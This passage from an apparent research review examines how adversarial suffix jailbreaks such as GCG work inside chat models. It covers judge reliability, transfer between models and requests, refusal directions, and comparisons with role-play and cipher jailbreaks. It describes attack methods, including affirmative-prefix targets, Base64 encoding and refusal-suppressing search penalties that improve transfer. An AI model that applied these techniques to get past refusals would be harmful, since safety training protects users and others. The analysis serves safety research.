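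Judges that score content can be wrong as well. In the hand-labelled replies of Zhu and colleagues, attacks on Gemma-2 had a true success rate of 10%, but existing content judges put it as high as nearly 40%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people rate 6,642 replies that the classifier StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

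Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same classifier, but we can't apply the 22% to their results because they required a higher score before counting a success. The flagged replies behind the 22% also came from five kinds of attack, one of which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and so gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake.

Judging errors can also make attacks look less successful than they were. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked judges against human labels for 596 replies. HarmBench's classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three small chat models acting as judges caught only 6–65% of the harmful replies.

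False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of harmless replies. If that held elsewhere, an attack with a true success rate p would appear to succeed at the rate

0.974p + 0.16(1 − p).

A true rate of 80% would appear as 81%, but a true rate of 10% would appear as 24%. Inflation is therefore likely to be worst for models that resist suffixes well.

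It is less clear how much judging errors weaken explanations. Random errors make a real correlation look weaker, so they could not alone have produced the link between hijacking and universality. Systematic errors could have, if suffixes with strong hijacking also tended to produce empty replies that look compliant. Having people rate a sample of the replies would show whether this happened.

### Small and old models

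Most studies of how suffixes work inside a model cover chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Ben-Tov and colleagues added 100 suffixes each for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 to those for Gemma 2. We still can't assume that the results extend to other models, especially since suffixes transferred inconsistently in tests across 13 open models.

Tests on larger models, such as those by Arditi and colleagues on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, mostly show whether suffixes work, not how they work. Tan and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They succeeded on only 4.0% of standard harmful requests and 12.3% of harmful coding requests. They attribute the low rates to the model's size, but they used a small search budget, and the model's training differs from that of the smaller models they tested.

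Reasoning could affect why suffixes work as well as how often they work. A reasoning model may generate a lot of reasoning between the chat template tokens and its answer, which gives it more chances to switch to a refusal. The explanation that the template tokens determine whether a model refuses may therefore not apply to reasoning models.

Safety training can also change the mechanism. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Llama3-8B to refuse through several directions at once. When they removed ten of these directions, the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. Weakening a single refusal direction would presumably not jailbreak such a model.

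Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, provides another test. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tried suffixes on adversarially trained classifiers but left models that generate text to future work. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) attacked a model that refines a whole reply over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Searches for suffixes mostly failed, while strings placed before the request did better. None of these studies traced how a suffix works inside a large reasoning model or an adversarially trained chat model.

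### What the sceptic concedes

Even a sceptic should accept that a single working suffix proves that a failure exists, once someone has read the reply and confirmed that it is harmful, because developers trained the model to refuse the request. This holds even if the string is fragile, the search aimed at a proxy, or automated judges are unreliable on average.

The failure looks worse because so many suffixes work. Llama-2-7B-Chat had thousands of working suffixes for a typical request that Liao and Sun jailbroke, so blocking the one that GCG reports would leave nearly all the others working.

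## Whether suffixes transfer between prompts and models, and what transfer shows

Testing a working suffix on other models helps show whether they share the weakness it exploits. The suffix should often work on models that weren't used to find it if many models share that weakness, but it should fail on them if the weakness is a quirk of one model's weights.

Researchers who treat successful transfer as evidence of a flaw in safety training have to rule out other things the models share, such as the ChatGPT conversations in Vicuna's training data. If they treat failed transfer as evidence of a quirk, they have to show that the suffix worked well on the model it was optimized on and that the other model was not simply harder to attack.

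### Transfer between models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested suffixes on 13 open chat models. They ran GCG on the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had given Zou and colleagues their best transfer, and made three suffixes for each combination. Some models answer harmful requests without any suffix, so they measured how many percentage points a suffix added to the attack success rate.

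The suffixes worked to some extent on several models, including MPT-7B and Koala-7B. But the average rise in attack success was close to zero on all six models whose developers had used preference optimization for safety: two sizes each of Llama-2 and Gemma, and two versions of Starling. Two other search methods gave similar results, so the poor transfer is not specific to GCG.

Suffixes made on the six preference-optimized models did not transfer consistently either, even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, which should be among the models most likely to share a weakness. This result is limited evidence, though, because suffixes made on the larger version raised the attack success rate on that version by only 4 points on average, and two of the three produced no harmful replies after a 24-hour search. If a suffix fails on the model it was made on, testing it on another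 model cannot show whether the two share a weakness. Suffixes made on the smaller version could fail on the larger one simply because the larger one is harder to attack.

Meade and colleagues do not think the 2023 results were wrong. When they followed the original procedure, including its list of refusal phrases and its choice of the best suffix, they got similar success rates on four open models. However, they had optimized the suffixes on three of the four (Guanaco-7B and both sizes of Vicuna), so only the MPT-7B result measured transfer. The attack failed completely on Llama-2-7B, for which the 2023 paper reports no transfer results. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

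Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict these findings in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. They made one GCG suffix for each of 50 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and five models. They conclude that some suffixes are "inherently universal and transferable" even though each was optimized for only one request on one model. The table shows the share of requests on which the best of the 50 suffixes worked.

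| Model used in the search | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 88% | 0% | 34% | 56% | 80% |
| Llama-3 | 0% | 18% | 26% | 84% | 94% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 4% | 0% | 82% | 94% | 100% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 2% | 2% | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 2% | 42% | 82% | 80% |

Much of the disagreement comes from reporting the success rate of the best suffix instead of the average. On Llama-2, the best suffix has a success rate of 88%, but the average is less than 3%. Such a gap can arise when very few suffixes work. For example, if one of 50 suffixes works on 44 of 50 requests and the others never work, the best suffix has a success rate of 88%, but the average is 44 successes in 2,500 attempts, or 1.8%. The best suffix for Llama-2 also worked on 80% of a separate set of requests, so its success was not just luck. Evidently a few suffixes work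 on many requests, but most do not. An attacker needs only the best one, but anyone who explains transfer by a shared weakness also has to explain why most suffixes fail to exploit it.

The choice of models also matters, because all the high transfer rates in the table are for Mistral and Vicuna, which are easy to jailbreak. No suffix from another model worked on more than 4% of requests to Llama-2 or 2% to Llama-3, and none transferred between Llama-2 and Llama-3 in either direction. The two studies' results therefore agree for the Llama models. The choice of judge probably explains little of the disagreement, because both teams used versions of Llama Guard. But Meade and colleagues cut replies off after 64 tokens, while Huang and colleagues cut them off after 1,024, so Huang and colleagues' judge had more text in which to find harm.

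The results for commercial models follow the same pattern. The best GCG suffix from Mistral v0.1 worked on 92% of requests to GPT-3.5, but no GCG suffix from any of the five models exceeded 2% on GPT-4 or 6% on GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues also report much higher rates for a new method, such as 76% on GPT-4o. But the search in that experiment started from a hand-written jailbreak, and the older version of the same search already reached 56%, so we can learn little from these rates about how well gibberish suffixes transfer.

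*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found similar limits in models from 2025. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The optimized strings had to make the agent follow those instructions, which is a different task from overcoming a refusal. Strings optimized on Qwen3-4B succeeded roughly 25–36% of the time within the Qwen family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study counted only cases in which the original search had succeeded, so these failures are more informative than those between the two sizes of Llama-2.

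Even so, transfer fails partly because of how researchers search for suffixes. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to improve transfer by removing unnecessary constraints from gradient-based attacks. If a better search produces suffixes that transfer more widely, differences between models cannot explain all of ordinary GCG's failures to transfer.

### Transfer between requests

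Transfer between requests to one model can show whether a suffix acts on refusal in general or only on the request used in the search, though not whether other models share a weakness. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, Llama-2 suffixes worked on 34% of the requests they were made for, while the best single suffix worked on 88%. GCG must therefore often stop far short of the best suffix for a request, since otherwise the suffixes made for each request would have worked at least as often as the single one. Results also varied widely between runs on the same request, and some requests consistently produced better suffixes than others.

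The topic of a request seems to matter little to whether a suffix works. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on models that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning also worked on requests about hate speech and controversial subjects, which the search had not used. They caution that the requests were similar in length and often in style. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that suffixes made for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests, 79% of requests about illegal activities and 100% of misinformation requests.

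*AnchorRep* also reports that suffixes with a higher final loss transferred better to new requests, possibly because a longer search fits the suffix too closely to one request and its affirmative target. On Mistral-7B, suffixes from only ten search steps transferred 30% of the time, though this test covered only eight requests. The result may reflect how easy Mistral models are to jailbreak, since Zhao and colleagues had already jailbroken the same family with suffixes built from harmless data.

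Ball and colleagues ran the largest study of which suffixes transfer. For each of four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B), they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred from one to the other.

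The researchers then defined three quantities based on the refusal direction. Let a be the activation at the end of the request alone, b the activation with the suffix added, and r the refusal direction:

refusal connectivity = a · r

suffix push = a · r − b · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (b − a) at right angles to r.

Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix. Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that activation, and orthogonal shift measures everything else the suffix changes.

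With the rescaled refusal direction from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), a request with activation (5, 6) has a refusal connectivity of 7.8. If a suffix changes the activation to (4, 1), the new dot product is 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2, so the suffix push is 7.8 − 3.2 = 4.6. The total change in activation is (−1, −5). The part along the refusal direction is (−2.76, −3.68), which leaves (1.76, −1.32). The orthogonal shift is the length of that remainder, 2.2.

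To relate these quantities to success, Ball and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression. If p is the probability that a suffix jailbreaks a given request, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × connectivity + β₂ × push + β₃ × shift + interactions + u + v.

The interactions let the effect of one quantity depend on another. u accounts for some requests being easier to jailbreak than others, and v accounts for differences between suffixes and between the requests used to make them. Without u and v, the regression would treat 99 results from one unusually strong suffix as independent evidence.

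The researchers put all three quantities on a common scale, so each coefficient gives the effect of an increase of one standard deviation. A coefficient of 1.06 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 3%. A coefficient of 3.61 multiplies the odds by about 37, which would raise the same 1% chance to about 27%.

The table gives the coefficients from regressions on each quantity alone and from the joint regression above. "n.s." means not statistically significant. The last two rows are for suffixes made on one model and tested on another.

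| Suffixes and target | Connectivity alone | Push alone | Shift alone | Connectivity, joint | Push, joint | Shift, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.31 (n.s.) | 2.59 | 1.44 | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna | −1.54 | 2.87 | 0.08 | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 3.56 | 2.54 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.07 (n.s.) | 1.28 | 1.06 | −0.18 (n.s.) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
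| Llama-3.2 to Qwen | – | – | – | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen to Llama-3.2 | – | – | – | −1.64 (n.s.) | −0.99 (n.s.) | 1.59 (n.s.) |

Suffix push predicts transfer between requests in all four models. Orthogonal shift is a less consistent predictor, and its coefficient in the joint regression is negative for Vicuna and Llama-2. On its own, refusal connectivity is significant only for Vicuna, where requests that strongly activate the refusal direction are harder to jailbreak.

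In the joint regression, connectivity also becomes significant for Qwen and Llama-2, but this may mostly follow from how suffix push is defined, as the starting activation minus the final one. If two requests receive the same push, the one that started higher also ends higher and is therefore more likely to be refused. The coefficient would be negative even if only the final activation mattered, so this result does not show that some requests are inherently harder to jailbreak.

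When suffixes are transferred from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, push again predicts success, which is some evidence that suffixes work similarly in both models. When they are transferred from Qwen to Llama-3.2, no factor is a significant predictor. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successful transfers, so the result does not show that suffixes work differently in the two models.

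The strong results for push are still correlations, so a weak refusal direction may be a sign of the decision to comply rather than its cause, as with the single suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied. The regression's three quantities and their interactions also explain about 69% of the variation for Qwen but only 19% for Llama-3.2.

### Whether pushing harder makes suffixes spread

Ball and colleagues tested their findings by intervention and found small effects. They had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times, then checked whether rephrasings that activated the refusal direction less were easier to jailbreak. The correlation between the change in activation and the change in success was −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama-3.2. Activation therefore accounted for about 0.6% of the variation for Qwen and 3% for Llama-3.2 (the squared correlations). Some rephrasings may also have put the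 request in a hypothetical setting, which could make it easier to jailbreak for other reasons.

They also changed the search on Llama-3.2 to favour suffixes with more push. At the best of six settings, success rose from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request, a relative increase of about half but a gain of less than one percentage point. At the strongest settings, success fell below its starting level. Favouring orthogonal shift raised success from 1.45% to 2.65% at best, but with only 2,000 combinations, that is a rise from 29 to 53 successes. Each suffix was tried on 20 requests, so a few good suffixes could account for the increase.

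Huang and colleagues made a similar change and saw a much larger effect. They penalized activation along the refusal direction of Llama-3-8B and replaced the standard affirmative target with an answer the model gave after they removed that direction. The resulting suffixes worked on 58% of the requests used to make them, compared with 2% for ordinary GCG. With the penalty and the standard target, suffixes still worked on 50%, so the penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Transfer to Vicuna rose from 12% to 82%, but transfer to Llama-2 rose only from 0% to 8%.

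This is better causal evidence than the regression, because a change aimed at one model's refusal direction made the suffixes work on other models. The two teams used different sizes and generations of Llama, and Huang and colleagues penalized the direction at every layer while Ball and colleagues measured it at one. Either difference could explain why the effects they found differed so much. The altered search may also be better at finding strong suffixes, as with the objectives that Cakar and colleagues compared. To test this, researchers could take suffixes from both searches that work equally well on the original model, and test whether the ones that suppress the refusal direction more strongly also transfer better.

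### Whether similar models fail together

If suffixes exploit something models share, they should transfer best between models that are most alike. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They measured similarity on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in a given model, then compared these neighbours between models:

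similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either.

Suppose we compare only three neighbours of one prompt. If they are A, B and C in one model and A, B and D in another, the models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the similarity is 0.5. The measure does not depend on refusals, because all the prompts are harmless.

The researchers then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and sampled ten replies to each. For each pair of models, they used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's average score on the first model predicted whether any of its ten replies from the second would be harmful. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the second model had scored higher on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

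When two models were highly similar, a prompt's strength on one always predicted well whether it would work on the other. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs, so similarity is not necessary for good prediction. AUROC measures how well researchers can predict transfer, not how often it happens. Two models could have a high AUROC even if very few prompts worked on the second, as long as those few were among the strongest on the first.

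Only two of the 33 attack types in this experiment were optimized suffixes. The rest included role-play, persuasion, encoded text and instructions about style. Suffixes made up 626 of the 10,329 prompts, or about 6%, so the overall pattern could hold even if suffixes did not follow it.

A second experiment did include newly optimized suffixes. Angell and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. So that the student would keep refusing harmful requests, they added 5,120 examples of its own refusals. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. In the pair with the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, GCG suffixes optimized on the student after this training transferred better to the teacher than suffixes optimized on the student before it.

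This is evidence that transfer can increase without shared safety data, since the student saw none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests. But imitation changed the student's writing style as well as the measured similarity. The researchers used the student's own answers, produced with its refusal direction removed, as targets for the suffix search, and after the training these probably sounded more like the teacher. Zhu and colleagues had found that GCG works much better with openings suited to the model under attack, so the change in style could explain part of the gain. Training the student on a third model's replies would help show whether imitating this particular teacher mattered.

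Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not just a failure of safety training to cover unfamiliar inputs. Their evidence fits both explanations, because if safety training leaves gaps, models that represent text in similar ways would probably have similar gaps.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a more natural test by fine-tuning eight publicly released chat models, each on five tasks such as mathematics and coding. Suffixes transferred much better from a released model to its own fine-tuned versions than to those of other models. The comparison tests different suffixes on the same target, so an easy target cannot explain the difference. Even so, the average success rate of GCG suffixes on their own model's fine-tuned versions ranged from only 9.4% to 39.6%.

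Tan and colleagues also tried to predict transfer using only the released model's activations. They trained a probe on jailbreak prompts labelled by whether they worked on some of the descendants, then tested it on a descendant left out of training. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose with layer depth and levelled off at about 75% or higher from the 15th layer. This held even when the left-out descendant had been trained on mathematics and the others had not.

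Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts transferred. In the main experiment, GCG prompts transferred to descendants of this model 24.4% of the time. If the probe's data had the same balance, always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time. The rise in accuracy with depth suggests that the probe found a real signal, but the signal may be weaker than the reported accuracy suggests.

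Suffixes made on a model do not always work on versions fine-tuned from it. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes made on released models stopped working altogether on versions adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. That adaptation was designed to defend against suffixes, unlike the fine-tuning on ordinary tasks in the study by Tan and colleagues. The weakness a suffix exploits can therefore survive training on mathematics or code, but may not survive training designed to remove it.

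### Separating safety training from other shared causes

When a suffix works on an unrelated model, we can reject the narrowest sceptical explanation, that it depends entirely on details of the first model's weights. But the transfer does not show what the models share that makes the suffix work. They may have learned from similar text, acquired similar habits of following instructions, or received safety training with the same flaw. Models derived from the same released model share all of these, so we cannot tell from their common failures which one matters.

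Meade and colleagues came closer to separating these causes with several models built from the base version of Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned one on a dataset that included a few hundred safety examples and another on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimized models. But after 100 steps of GCG, suffixes raised the attack success rate by at least 40 points on both models and did not raise it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes from other models also transferred well to the model trained with the safety examples but hardly at all to Llama-2-7B-Chat, even when the researchers picked the best of 21 sources for each.

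These models share a pretrained base, so pretraining alone cannot determine which of them a suffix defeats. The model trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies learned to refuse but did not acquire the original's resistance to suffixes, so that resistance evidently does not transfer through examples of replies.

The evidence that preference optimization protects models against these suffixes is mixed. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without preference optimization, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suspect that the model or dataset was too small. Qwen2.5-3B was trained with preference optimization, yet suffixes transferred between requests more readily on it than on any of the other three models that Ball and colleagues tested, including Vicuna, which had only fine-tuning. The amount and variety of safety data may matter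 more than the training method.

The reverse of this experiment has yet to be done. Researchers could take models with different pretraining and compare how often suffixes transfer between them in two conditions, one where all the models get the same safety training and one where each gets a different kind. If suffixes transferred more often when the safety training matched, and worked equally well in both conditions on the models they were optimized on, that would be direct evidence that safety training is part of what they exploit.

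## Whether suffixes and other jailbreaks exploit the same weakness

Before GCG appeared in 2023, people jailbroke chatbots by hand. They told the model to play a villain, put the request into a cipher, or argued that an answer would do some good. If suffixes reveal a general flaw in safety training, these methods should exploit the same flaw, and the model's internal activations should show a similar failure. If each method works differently, explaining how suffixes work would not explain the other jailbreaks, however widely suffixes transfer.

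### Explanations that needed no search

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied jailbreaks against commercial chatbots whose internals they could not inspect, and proposed two ways safety training fails.

One weakness is known as competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. For example, a user might make a harmful request and tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and the most plausible continuation is then an answer rather than a refusal.

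The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns from far more kinds of text in its original training than in its safety training, so it may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The standard example is Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models can read it, but the examples of refusals in safety training are mostly in ordinary language.

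Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply. This helps explain why jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives are so effective, since an instruction to begin with a cheerful phrase, for example, dictates the opening.

Research on suffixes supports the idea of competing objectives and adds detail. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin with an affirmative response, while the cheerful phrase is requested directly in the prompt. The suffixes that produced numbered points also fit, since a learned format competed with refusal and often overrode it. Experiments on Gemma2-2B that cut and restored the route to the chat template tokens show where in the model this competition is resolved, which Wei and colleagues could not see from outside. But it is often unclear what competes with refusal when a suffix is gibberish, because it contains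 no instruction that a reader can identify.

There is less evidence that suffixes exploit mismatched generalization. Like gibberish suffixes, random strings are unlike the text in safety training, but they left the refusal direction strong in the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, so unfamiliar text alone is not enough to weaken it. A cipher replaces the words of a request, so the model may fail to recognize the harm, whereas a suffix leaves the request in plain language and cannot change what the model computes at those words. Suffixes therefore provide little evidence about whether models recognize harm in an unfamiliar form.

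This gap matters because ciphers are prominent among the jailbreaks that professional testers use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, government safety institutes and published papers. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and adversarial suffixes. The researchers chose them for breadth, so the numbers do not show how common each kind is.

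### One vector against many jailbreaks

Some of the best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They studied 25 types of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, and computed a vector for each type from the average change it makes to the model's activations:

v = mean(activation with the jailbreak − activation without it).

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky then subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak while the model processed jailbreaks of another type. This made the other jailbreaks less successful, even when the two types were unrelated in meaning. The researchers suggest that different jailbreaks may work through similar internal mechanisms.

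However, a vector could work against many jailbreaks simply because subtracting it makes refusal more likely. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, a suffix changes the activation by (−3, −1), and a role-play prompt changes it by (1, −6). These changes are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.16. But both reduce the activation along the refusal direction, the suffix by 2.6 and the role-play prompt by 4.2. Subtracting the suffix's vector during the role-play attack would restore 2.6 of the lost 4.2, which might be enough to bring back the refusal. The two jailbreaks would both weaken refusal, but possibly in different ways. If the vectors still worked after researchers had removed their components along the refusal direction, the case for a common mechanism would be much stronger.

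Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky also examined whether jailbreaks might work by making the model represent a request as less harmful. Many jailbreaks did reduce the activation of a harmfulness direction, but the size of the reduction did not correspond to how often they succeeded. The abstract of the version published in 2026 still describes a noticeable reduction for effective jailbreaks. A reduction could be common without determining whether a jailbreak succeeds. The jailbreaks tested also did not include Base64 or ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so the results do not cover the jailbreaks that mismatched generalization explains best.

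### Signals for "Sure" and "Sorry"

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, looked for a common mechanism in individual parts of the model. They compared seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each attention head, they calculated how strongly its output favoured a word of refusal over a word of compliance:

refusal score = output · u("Sorry") − output · u("Sure"),

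where u(word) is the vector that the model uses to compute the score of that word. These are the words for Llama-2-7B, and other models had their own pairs. In each model, one head contributed most to refusing harmful prompts and another contributed most to complying with safe ones.

The table gives the activity of these two heads in two of the models. Each head's activity is scaled so that 1 is its average on safe prompts for the compliance head and on harmful prompts for the refusal head.

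| Prompt | Llama-2-7B: compliance head | Llama-2-7B: refusal head | Vicuna-7B: compliance head | Vicuna-7B: refusal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| GCG suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| PAIR (prompts refined by other models) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
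| ReNeLLM (request rewritten inside another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN (evolved from a hand-written jailbreak) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated hand-written templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The jailbreaks that He and colleagues tested evidently shift the balance between refusal and compliance signals in different ways. On Llama-2-7B, GCG suffixes left the refusal head fully active and raised the compliance head almost to its level for safe requests. GPTFuzz cut the refusal signal by more than two-thirds but barely raised the compliance signal. DeepInception suppressed the refusal signal and strengthened the compliance signal. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that all seven methods do both, which He and colleagues repeat as a general pattern in a later paper, *JailbreakScope*.

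The GCG result also complicates the idea that suffixes work by weakening refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix sharply reduced the contributions of the main refusal heads in Qwen 1.8B, but the main refusal head in Llama-2-7B kept working. Llama-2 is also the family where, with the default system prompt, suffixes succeeded more often than removing the refusal direction. Both findings would make sense if suffixes against Llama-2 mainly add a signal to comply. But one head is a small part of the model, and the contribution scores are estimates that don't test the effect of switching a head off.

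The same method can also affect different models in different ways. GPTFuzz suppressed the refusal head in Llama-2-7B but not in Vicuna-7B, although Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama and the same two heads matter most in both. An explanation of how a method works on one model may therefore not hold for another.

He and colleagues also trained probes to separate harmful prompts from safe ones and applied them to the jailbreaks. The safer the probe rated a jailbreak, the more the jailbreak shifted the two heads towards compliance, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. They take this as evidence that jailbreaks deceive the model about harm. But the probes read the last token before the reply, so they may have learned to predict the reply instead of detecting harm. When the researchers translated the probes' directions into words, the clearest results were "Sure" and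 "cannot", which are ways to open a reply. If the probe scores and the shifts in the heads both reflect how the model is about to begin its reply, we would expect them to correlate.

Some jailbreaks succeeded even though the model began its reply by refusing. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal signal was strong at the start of the reply and faded as the model wrote. The view that safety training is shallow does not predict this, because on that view an opening refusal should normally keep the rest of the reply safe.

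### Probes that fail on unseen jailbreaks

The main evidence against a common mechanism comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They wrote each of 300 harmful requests in 36 forms, one plain and 35 using different jailbreak methods, and ran the resulting 10,800 prompts on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether the jailbreak would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could detect more complicated patterns.

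When the training data included every type of jailbreak, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful types and trained probes with one type left out at a time. Accuracy on the omitted type was often below chance and averaged less than 70% in most cases. Only a few probes exceeded 80%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of prompts.

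This study provides little evidence about optimized suffixes. GCG was one of the 35 methods, but the researchers describe their prompts as model-agnostic, so they apparently did not optimize a new suffix for each model. The AutoDAN prompt in their appendix addresses the model as "Mistral", which also suggests that all five models received the same text. Suffixes often fail on models they were not optimized for, so the GCG suffix may have succeeded too rarely to be among the ten methods in the main test, and failed attempts cannot show how successful suffixes work.

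(The same AutoDAN prompt asks for two replies, a normal one and an unrestricted one. If the AutoDAN prompts in *JailbreakLens* did so too, a refusal followed by an answer was simply what they requested, and the challenge to the shallow account is weaker.)

Even for the other jailbreaks, a probe can fail on an unseen type that works by the same mechanism, because it may have learned to recognize types of jailbreak instead of the cause of their success. Suppose the training data contain 100 role-play prompts, of which 90 succeed, and 100 prompts in a strange format, of which 10 succeed. A probe that predicts success for every role-play prompt and failure for every other prompt would be right 90% of the time without detecting anything about refusal. If a new method resembled role-play but succeeded only 10% of the time, the probe would be right 10% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers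 of successes and failures, its accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance.

A probe may also detect a shared signal but use the wrong threshold to separate success from failure. A new type of jailbreak might raise every prompt's score enough that the probe predicts success for all of them, even though the prompts that succeed still score higher than those that fail. Accuracy would then be poor, but AUROC would be high because it measures only the ranking.

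Scarce data could also explain some of the failures. On Llama-3.2-3B, the most successful method worked on 14% of the 300 requests (about 42), and the median method worked on 2% (about six). The probes generalized consistently better on Ministral-8B, where the median method worked on 26% of requests. The larger number of successful jailbreaks could explain this, but so could the model's lack of explicit safety training, if different jailbreaks need different ways around that training.

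Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not find. They also used the probes to change the models' activations, which raised or lowered compliance with 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. So the probes had found something that affects compliance even without a jailbreak. But the probes' training data included requests of this kind, so this was not a test on an entirely new kind of prompt.

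The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky showed that one change to the activations can counter many jailbreaks, and Kirch and colleagues showed that their probes could not find a simple pattern of success common to every jailbreak. Both would be true if jailbreaks started in different ways but ended by shifting the same balance between refusal and compliance.

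### Registering harm without refusing

Finding that suffixes and other jailbreaks all reduce activity related to refusal would explain little. Nearly every successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing, so such a drop is unsurprising. We would learn more from knowing whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last chat template token. They focused on mistakes the model made without a jailbreak. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations close to those of harmful requests it refused. At the last template token, their activations were instead close to those of harmless requests it accepted. The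 activations therefore mainly reflected harmfulness at the first position and the model's reply at the second. Models also refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing, so refusals seem to form at those tokens at least some of the time.

They computed a harmfulness direction from the first place and compared it with the refusal direction from the second. On Llama-2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to the team's conference slides. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make a model refuse, so the researchers could not distinguish the directions by refusals alone. Instead, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the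 refusal direction usually left it at "No".

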